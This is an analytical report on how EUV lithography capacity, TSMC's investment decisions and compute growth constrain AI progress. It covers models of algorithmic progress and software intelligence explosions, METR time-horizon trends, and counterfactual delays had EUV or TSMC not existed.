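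To fill one gigawatt with Nvidia's Rubin chips, manufacturers need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

Patel puts the total at 2 million once the other wafers are included. That leaves 0.9 million passes for 176,000 wafers, or about five each, which is plausible because most of them are memory wafers and memory uses EUV for fewer layers. He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

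75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. The same machines can produce chips for another gigawatt the next year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed speed. ASML rates its current standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's figure of 75. Fabs get less than that in practice because some layers need a longer exposure and many machines are older models, but the actual average could well be above 75.

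| Wafers per hour | Passes per machine each year | Machines needed to supply 1 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel's assumption) | 590,000 | 3.4 |
| 125 | 990,000 | 2.0 |
| 220 (ASML's rating) | 1.7 million | 1.2 |

Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt may also be too high. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four big designers used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch also estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If half of those chips were sold in 2025 (an assumption), each gigawatt took about 27,000 logic wafers, less than half of Patel's figure. Epoch leaves out the general-purpose processors and networking chips in a Rubin system, which may explain part of the gap. A reasonable range is therefore between one and three and a half machines per gigawatt, with Patel's estimate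 at the high end.

Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers had 250–300 EUV machines. ASML planned to make about 65 more that year, which would bring the total to about 340. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would be enough for nearly 100 gigawatts a year if the machines made only AI chips. The United States was adding about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, which would need only 70 machines. EUV machines were therefore not yet the main limit, but chipmakers were short of finished fabs to put them in.

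Patel expected about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year. ASML has since announced faster growth and could make roughly 110 machines in 2028, a level Patel didn't expect until about 2030. If output then stayed at 110 a year, there would be about 755 machines in 2030, only 8% more than he assumed, because the stock builds up over many years.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt of capacity every week by 2030. That would take 182 EUV machines, about a quarter of the world's total. Four companies with the same goal would need almost all of them, leaving few for making phone, laptop or car chips. If each machine processed 125 wafers an hour, however, the four companies would need only a little over half. Patel's forecast of an EUV shortage is plausible, but it depends on how much faster the machines get.

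There are already signs of strain in the supply of chipmaking equipment. In July TSMC said it saw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, but by October it called the supply tight. Chipmakers are eager to place orders with ASML for as far ahead as 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

Buyers could afford to pay ASML several times more for its machines. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt of data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. But ASML has raised its prices no faster than it has improved its machines, and higher prices would not quickly increase output. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the optics, all of them highly specialised.

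### Electricity and money

Extra chips are of little use if data centres can't get enough electricity. In January Wei asked about this at the cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers. They told him that they had started arranging their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. In October TSMC, which had sent a team to the United States to check, said that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for electricity, construction and its customers' finances, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026.

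TSMC has a commercial interest in this answer, and it was speaking on a day when Asian chip shares were falling. But other evidence from 2026 also suggests that chips were scarcer than power. If cloud companies had lacked the power to run the chips they were buying, they would probably have cut their orders, and memory prices would have fallen instead of tripling.

Rental prices are less helpful for determining whether chips or electricity are in short supply. AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour for the H100, an older Nvidia processor that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. An installed H100 already has power, so its rental price would rise if either were in short supply.

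Power and construction still cause local delays. Patel reports that data centres are behind schedule at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller cloud companies. He doesn't expect electricity to limit the United States for long, because companies can install gas turbines on site when the grid is too slow, but there is no similar substitute for a fab.

Money could become a tighter limit than either. Chip shares fell in October partly because investors doubted that AI companies could keep financing so much construction, and partly because they feared higher interest rates. If AI companies cut back sharply, the fabs due in 2028 would open during a glut of chips. TSMC's later expansion might then look like a bigger mistake than its caution in 2023 and 2024, even though that caution would still have slowed AI in 2026.

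### What competition would have changed

Thompson believes that only competition will make TSMC build faster. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would have a reason to risk building too many fabs, and the competitor's fabs would add to total capacity. But chip designers would first have to give the competitor enough orders to justify its investment. Wei told analysts in July that changing foundries was not simple. Moving a chip takes years and the new process may turn out worse, so each designer has good reason to stay with TSMC.

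The memory chip industry is the best available test of Thompson's idea, and it doesn't support it very well. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron compete with one another, yet all three stopped building when prices fell and were late to see what AI would need. Competition had helped push them into losses, which left them with less money and less willing to take risks. Competition doesn't help companies predict demand, though it may make them less deliberately cautious.

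A competitor to TSMC would also have needed EUV machines from ASML. That might not have mattered much in 2023, when these machines were not the main limit on supply, but it could matter a great deal by 2028. If ASML is selling every machine it can make, a second strong foundry would mostly take machines that TSMC would have bought.

Competition would therefore have helped most in the first years after ChatGPT. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, so its response came about two years late. If a strong competitor had removed the whole delay, some of the 3 nm capacity due in 2027 and 2028 could have arrived up to two years earlier. The additional AI chips would probably have arrived only a year or less earlier, because packaging and memory limited production until at least the end of 2025.

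## How far AI progress depends on more chips

If a strong rival had pushed TSMC to build sooner, AI companies might have had more chips up to a year earlier. It is less clear that better AI models would have arrived a year earlier, because companies also improve their models through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same capability from less compute.

AI companies use compute to train models, run experiments on new methods, and run finished models (inference). Experiments take most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training runs of models it released.

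A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months.

### A model of compute and capability

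What would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer with a model built from two equations. The first is

time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the compute. F can be almost any smooth function.

The second equation comes from the economics of research and describes how fast A improves:

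improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that goes into experiments. The exponent λ (not a wavelength here) shows how much extra experiments help, and β shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate therefore settles where the two keep pace:

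growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

When compute grows as fast as it has in recent years, this takes only months.

If a company also keeps dividing its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies γ was roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

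Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Each doubling of compute then brings 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9, doublings of the time horizon. About half of that gain comes from the larger training run, and the rest from better algorithms that the company finds by running more experiments.

### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained several sizes of model with nearly the same methods, so compute varies within each family while algorithms barely change. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families.

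The data roughly fit a single slope, which explained 90.6% of the variation within model families over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

This evidence is limited. It covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. About half of compute's effect in the model depends on that untested link.

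Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. Models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. If models must succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the slowdown delays this milestone by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If γ declines as compute grows, as the flattening may indicate, the delays would be longer still.

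The result depends on the assumption that research labour does not limit progress, so the second equation leaves labour out. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem, because their number and ability can grow much faster than those of human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model stops applying if software alone starts to accelerate AI progress.

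### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI progress could plausibly accelerate without new chips. Once AI systems can do all AI research, better algorithms provide more and better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. These AI researchers still need existing chips to run on.

The two sides use the same equation for algorithmic progress but disagree about E. Whitfill and colleagues take E to be experimental compute, which grows only when companies get more chips. If E is research labour instead, and AI does all the research, then E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

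growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

so progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and the plausible range for two of the fields extends below 1. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

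Existing chips could run a very large AI research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

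Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

### Whether experiments need more chips

Millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, presents this objection with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

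speed of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All quantities are multiples of today's. The number ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so if compute stays at today's level of 1, the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
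| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI cited a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4. At that value, a software-driven acceleration would stop early.

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become much smarter or think faster. They also come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI labour could grow by many orders of magnitude. And a company with more efficient algorithms can run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

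Another problem with the formula, raised in a comment on the essay's Alignment Forum version, is that it treats labour and compute as if they were in balance today. A company with today's chips but only one slow researcher could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would barely speed it up.

Direct evidence on AI research is thin. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers and compute can replace each other at AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour replaces compute easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and there labour can hardly replace compute. On the table's measure, the highest possible speed then falls to about 1, so extra AI researchers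 achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

Davidson replies to the second version that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

But some of that algorithmic progress may have depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale but 2.5 times at the scale of frontier models. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in a large training run than in a small one. If compute stopped growing, new methods might bring smaller gains than before. Chan and colleagues say the estimates of λ/β could therefore be too high, because they come from years when compute was also growing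 quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, doesn't resolve this because it deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year. At recent rates, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, that increase would take more than four years.

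### The evidence from 2026

AI already does a lot of the work at the leading AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

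It is harder to tell how much faster this makes research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that research speeds up much less if other inputs are the bottleneck. If half of a project's time goes into coding and half into work that AI can't speed up, the project would finish only twice as fast even if coding took no time.

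Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each improvement in AI models has to increase research effort for progress to accelerate without more compute or more human researchers. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They assume that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. A 4.5-point improvement therefore has to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

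The actual gain seems to be smaller. Engineers at Anthropic said Claude had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the best Claude models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. If their productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that λ/β is 1. Chan and colleagues report a range of 1.2 to 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%. The engineers' own figure of 9% would then be close to the threshold or slightly above it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

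METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but its findings are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR thought AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

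Models also remain weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Human researchers may therefore limit how fast the software loop runs, even as AI takes over the coding.

AI labour is already speeding up research to some extent, so Whitfill and colleagues' assumption is no longer strictly true. But the evidence doesn't show that AI progress could keep accelerating itself on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems that do research also need the same chips as experiments, so a company that lost half of its chips would have to cut back on AI labour, experiments, or both.

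### Time horizons have outrun compute

More recent data are a harder test of the compute model. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's 2026 estimates. At the current rate, they double about every 3.6 months. Meanwhile, growth in chip sales has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

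Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the total computing power of the world's AI chips instead of new sales, and covers the years since 2022, including the surge. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work chips can do when they run AI agents. That capacity grew faster than raw computing power.

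| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (You) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year (Li) | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
| Training compute of leading models, since 2010 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 4–5× | 5–6 months |
| Time horizon (*METR time horizons now 10x year*) | 10× | 3.6 months |

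The model uses the research compute of a single leading company, which none of these figures measures exactly. A company's research compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips. But at 0.89 doublings of the time horizon per doubling of compute, it would have to grow almost 14-fold a year to explain a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Reliable figures for recent models are scarce. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a guess of about 10²⁷ operations for the model's training, which is roughly on the long-run trend. Different measures of compute therefore probably don't explain the whole gap.

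Errors in measuring the time horizon don't seem to explain it either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of two or more. However, the public data can't rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

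A better explanation is that companies changed how they use compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability, including the time horizon, sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. At about the same time, companies began using more compute to run each model and much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

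Both changes can raise capability faster than total compute grows, but not forever. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold by moving another 9% of the budget to it. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, it can grow much further only if the whole budget grows. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November 2026 update.

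AI's contribution to research may explain some of the recent speed, but it can't easily explain how the acceleration started. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues note that, as of February 2025, studies had not established any productivity gain from AI coding tools.

The forecast's dates already look too late. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours (plausible range 5 to 66) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. A one-month horizon, about 170 working hours, is less than four doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach it in 2027, two years earlier than the old trend implies and six years earlier than the slowdown forecast.

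The later data therefore contradict the model's fixed ratio between compute and capability, but they don't show that compute no longer matters, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of it. The acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure that Epoch AI studied, a test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Chips might still limit progress in other kinds of work much as they did before 2024.

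### Turning lost compute into lost time

The model gives a simple way to estimate how much a shortage of chips would delay AI. If compute doubles every D months and companies suddenly lose some of it, leaving them with 1/k of what they would have had, they need log₂(k) doublings to get back to where they were:

delay = log₂(k) × D

With a nine-month doubling time, having half the compute costs nine months, and having a quarter costs eighteen.

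This rule assumes that losing compute also slows algorithmic progress, because companies run fewer experiments. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year regardless, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3), doubling about every four months, and companies would make up the loss sooner.

| Compute remaining | Delay if algorithmic progress slows too | Delay if algorithms keep improving threefold a year |
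|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |
| Half | 9 months | 4 months |
| A quarter | 18 months | 8 months |
| A tenth | 30 months | 14 months |

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the delay starts close to the figures in the right-hand column, because existing algorithms remain available. It then grows towards those in the middle column as the missing experiments add up. If AI researchers could drive progress with few experiments, the delay might be shorter than the right-hand column shows.

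The loss and the doubling time have to refer to the same quantity. Losing half of a year's new chips is a smaller loss than losing half of all chips. When sales double every nine months, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Halving them would remove about 30% of the total, a delay of a little under five months. The leading AI companies might be delayed less, since they can outbid other buyers for the remaining chips.

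A lasting fall in the growth rate has a different effect, because the delay keeps increasing. If the doubling time rises from D₁ to D₂ months, each year of slower growth costs

12 × (1 − D₁/D₂) months

If the doubling time lengthened from nine months to twelve, AI would fall three months further behind its earlier pace each year. After four years it would be a year behind, which is a longer delay than a single halving of compute would cause.

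## Whether AI would have come later without EUV or TSMC

OpenAI almost certainly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on chips that TSMC made without EUV. If EUV had failed, AI would probably have developed much as it did until about 2023. The effect on later years is less certain. The effect of TSMC never existing is even harder to estimate, because history would have been different from 1987, when the company was founded.

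Estimating the delay requires converting lost compute into lost time. Each halving of compute delays AI by about nine months if algorithmic progress slows too, and by about four months if algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

### The chips that trained GPT-4

According to Nvidia, TSMC made the A100, a data-centre processor released in 2020, with its N7 process. N7 relied entirely on DUV (Shilov, 2019). Nvidia used N7 even though TSMC had been producing the next version, N7+, in volume since the second quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019). N7+ was TSMC's first EUV process. It used EUV for up to four layers, fitted 15–20% more transistors into the same area and used 10% less power.

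OpenAI has not confirmed which chips it used to train GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits details of the hardware and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. Microsoft executives have said that GPT-4 was trained on a supercomputer their company delivered in 2022, but the public statements collected in *Microsoft supercomputers* don't name its chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the training used about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days.

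That estimate is plausible. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so 20,000 of them could do about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. SemiAnalysis's figure for GPT-4's training is 2.15 × 10²⁵, or 42% of that maximum. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 48% for BLOOM, another large model trained on A100s.

GPT-4 also could not have been trained on Nvidia's next processor, the H100, because its training finished in August 2022 and the first H100 systems were due to ship that October, according to *NVIDIA* (Smith, 2022). If OpenAI used the older V100 instead, the conclusion is the same, because that 12 nm chip predates EUV.

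The H100 is made on a 5 nm-family process, which uses EUV. By November 2023, Microsoft was running at least 14,400 H100s in one machine. EUV therefore began to matter for frontier AI in 2023, four years after it reached phones.

### If EUV had failed

The chip industry has already been through one long delay to EUV. In the mid-1990s its official roadmap predicted that chipmakers would need a new kind of lithography by 2005 to keep up with Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. EUV arrived 14 years after that date, but chips kept improving in the meantime because engineers found ways to get finer detail from DUV.

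Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without EUV by using older DUV lithography. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV, though ASML has an interest in making EUV look good. TSMC's DUV-based N7 process was a commercial success, and China's SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines, has also reached 7 nm.

Finer nodes would have been much harder to make without EUV. A 5 nm chip might need as many as 100 steps without it, according to Works in Progress. If each step ruined 0.5% of the chips (an illustrative figure), 34 steps would ruin 16% of them and 100 steps would ruin 39%. Each wafer would also spend longer in the fab, so a fab of the same size would produce fewer wafers.

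AI companies could have paid for this more easily than phone makers. Cottier and colleagues found that AI chips averaged 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training a leading model. If difficult manufacturing had raised the price of those chips by half, that cost would have risen by 22%. But phone makers paid for most of TSMC's new nodes, and Apple might have refused to pay for a 100-step chip. In that case, AI chips could have stayed near 7 nm for years.

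Comparing the A100 with the H100 gives an idea of the loss. Wccftech lists 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres for the A100 and 80 billion on 814 for the H100, or 50% more per square millimetre. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the H100 is about 3.2 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Measured in doublings, only about a third of that improvement came from packing transistors closer together. Some of the rest came from better design, which doesn't need EUV, and some came from faster, more efficient transistors, which partly depend on it.

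Nvidia then made another large improvement while staying on almost the same node. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, mainly because it joins two dies. A company without EUV could have done the same with 7 nm dies, though it would have needed more electricity for the same amount of computing.

| Assumed effect on AI chips in 2026 | Compute remaining | Delay if algorithmic progress slows too | Delay if algorithms keep improving |
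|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra density is lost | Two thirds | 5 months | 2 months |
| Chips are also slower and less efficient | Half | 9 months | 4 months |
| Fabs also produce half as many working chips | A quarter | 18 months | 8 months |

Spending data offer a separate check. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training leading models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 1.4-fold a year. Together, these imply that training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Higher spending accounted for almost three quarters of those doublings. AI would have fallen behind by 1.6 months a year if the lack of EUV had halved the rate at which chips became better value, and by 3.2 months a year if value had stopped improving altogether. Over the four years from 2023 to 2026, the total delay would have been between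 six and 13 months.

The two methods give overlapping estimates, so a delay of a few months to a year by the end of 2026 seems most likely, with 18 months as a pessimistic case. The spending method may overstate the loss because it leaves out the gains from less precise number formats, which designers could have adopted without EUV.

By 2026, a five-year delay to EUV would have had almost the same effect as a complete failure. More than three years passed between the first EUV products and the first H100 systems. If EUV had reached production in 2024 and the same gap had followed, Nvidia's first AI chip made with EUV would have appeared in about 2027. After that, the delay would have shrunk as chipmakers caught up, whereas without EUV it would have kept growing.

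### If another company had led instead of TSMC

TSMC could have lost its lead as late as the 2010s, for example if Apple had stayed with Samsung or chosen Intel. Its rivals were often close behind. Intel was about a year behind with its equivalent of TSMC's 7 nm chips. Samsung started using EUV in the same year as TSMC, though Intel took four years longer. IBM was no longer an alternative, because GlobalFoundries had taken over its chip factories.

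Samsung was less capable than the dates it started production suggest. Its yields at 3 nm were 30–40%, against more than 80% at TSMC, so it needed at least 2 to 2.7 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

But Samsung would have had far more practice if it had TSMC's customers. TSMC's foundry revenue is about 12 times Samsung's, which is 3.6 doublings. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of experience, as Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, 12 times the experience would cut Samsung's costs by about 55%. This would cancel most or all of its disadvantage in yield. The calculation is crude, since revenue is a poor measure of experience and modern processors may not follow the pattern of old memory chips. Still, it suggests that Samsung would have performed better as the leading foundry than its actual record implies.

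Samsung made Nvidia's 2020 gaming chips, which shows that it could supply a whole generation of large graphics processors. But TSMC still made Nvidia's most demanding chip, the A100, and Nvidia soon moved the gaming chips back to TSMC.

If the leading foundry had been one node behind TSMC, AI companies might have had two thirds as much compute, judging by the density gain from the A100 to the H100. That would have delayed AI by two to five months. With Samsung's actual yields and no improvement from experience, the delay would have been four to 13 months. A foundry that is two or three years behind can delay AI by less than that, because AI companies can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. This only works if the foundry has built enough fabs, and a rival might have invested more or less boldly than TSMC did.

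The outcome is much less certain if TSMC had never existed. Singapore's Chartered and Taiwan's UMC both became foundries, but Chartered may have copied TSMC, and UMC only began converting to a foundry in 1995. A company like Nvidia might have struggled in the meantime. Before TSMC, chip designers used Japanese manufacturers, which could put their own products first when their fabs were full and could learn from a customer's designs. IBM made chips for Nvidia in 2003, but Nvidia was already established by then.

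Researchers trained their first successful deep neural networks on graphics chips designed for video games. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares two experiments in recognising cats. Google used 16,000 CPU cores (the processing units of ordinary computers) in 2012, and a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics chips. Suppose a computer with 16 CPU cores cost as much as one graphics chip. Google's system would then have cost about 250 times as much as the later one. If the computing power a dollar bought in ordinary processors doubled every two years, they would have needed eight doublings, or about 16 years, to catch up.

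A delay of 16 years is an extreme case, since people would have wanted video games even without Nvidia, and Intel or another large manufacturer could have sold graphics chips. Researchers had begun trying neural networks on these chips by 2004, years before the breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012, so the chips could have arrived a little late without delaying the breakthroughs as much. If the lack of a foundry had delayed graphics chips by up to three years, AI might have come zero to three years later, though that range is based mostly on judgement.

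EUV could also have come later without TSMC. A TSMC researcher proposed the immersion method that made ASML rich, and the two companies' engineers worked so closely on EUV that a TSMC director called them "one team". Together they redesigned the light source to use tin droplets about half the original size. These produced as much light with less debris, so the mirror that collects the light lasted longer. Samsung and Intel had also invested in ASML and could have done this work, but perhaps more slowly.

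If losing TSMC and losing EUV each cut compute by a certain fraction, the two delays add up. For example, if AI companies had two thirds of their compute without TSMC, and the lack of EUV halved that, they would be left with a third, and the delay would be 5 + 9 = 14 months. This sum probably overstates the combined delay, because TSMC owed part of its lead to adopting EUV early.

### If the industry had grown up in another country

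The same fabs might instead have stood in the United States or Japan. For example, an Apple contract might have put Intel in first place, and Nikon might have won the race to EUV.

Chips would probably have cost a little more to make in the United States. Machines account for around 70% of the lifetime cost of an advanced fab, and they cost about the same everywhere. If everything else had cost 50% more, the total would have risen by about 15%. Even if the supply of compute had fallen in proportion, AI would have been delayed by less than two months.

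Chips are also easy to ship, so they can be used far from where they are made. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its global dataset and China 15%, although TSMC made almost all leading AI chips in Taiwan. Moving the fabs would have had little effect on who could train frontier models, as long as trade continued.

Locating the factories outside Taiwan would mainly have changed how a halt in trade affects chip supply. Factories in Texas would not have been exposed to a Chinese blockade, as those in Taiwan are. Japan would have been a smaller improvement, because it is closer to China and has frequent earthquakes. Location affects the timing of AI mainly if a war, disaster or export ban occurs.

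Locating the EUV supplier in another country would also have changed which government could ban exports. Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines because the Netherlands blocks the sales on national security grounds. The United States could have made that decision alone if America's Silicon Valley Group had become the supplier, and Japan would have made it if Nikon had. About 80% of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to companies in Europe and the Middle East, which limits its exposure to American or Asian restrictions. The United States still has some leverage because the machines' light source comes from Cymer in San Diego.

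If chip designers, fabs and data centres had all been in the United States, the US government could have cut off foreign rivals or slowed AI at home without asking an ally. If Japan had instead ended up with both the leading foundry and the only EUV supplier, the US government would probably have paid for a competitor, and the industry might now be less concentrated than it is. American companies had already formed the research consortium Sematech in 1987, when the United States feared losing its chip industry to Japan.

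### Different chips might have favoured different AI

All these estimates assume that researchers would have used the same methods with less compute. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gives a reason to doubt this. She coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be better.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, by the 1960s, and had most of the other components by the end of the 1980s. But neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and CPUs were bad at this because they worked through instructions one at a time and were often delayed by fetching data from memory. Most of the special machines that some companies built in the 1980s and 1990s suited the rule-based AI of the day, and the few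 neural-network chips had no consumer market to pay for improvements. In what she calls a "hardware fluke", graphics chips could do many multiplications at once, and gamers had already paid for their development.

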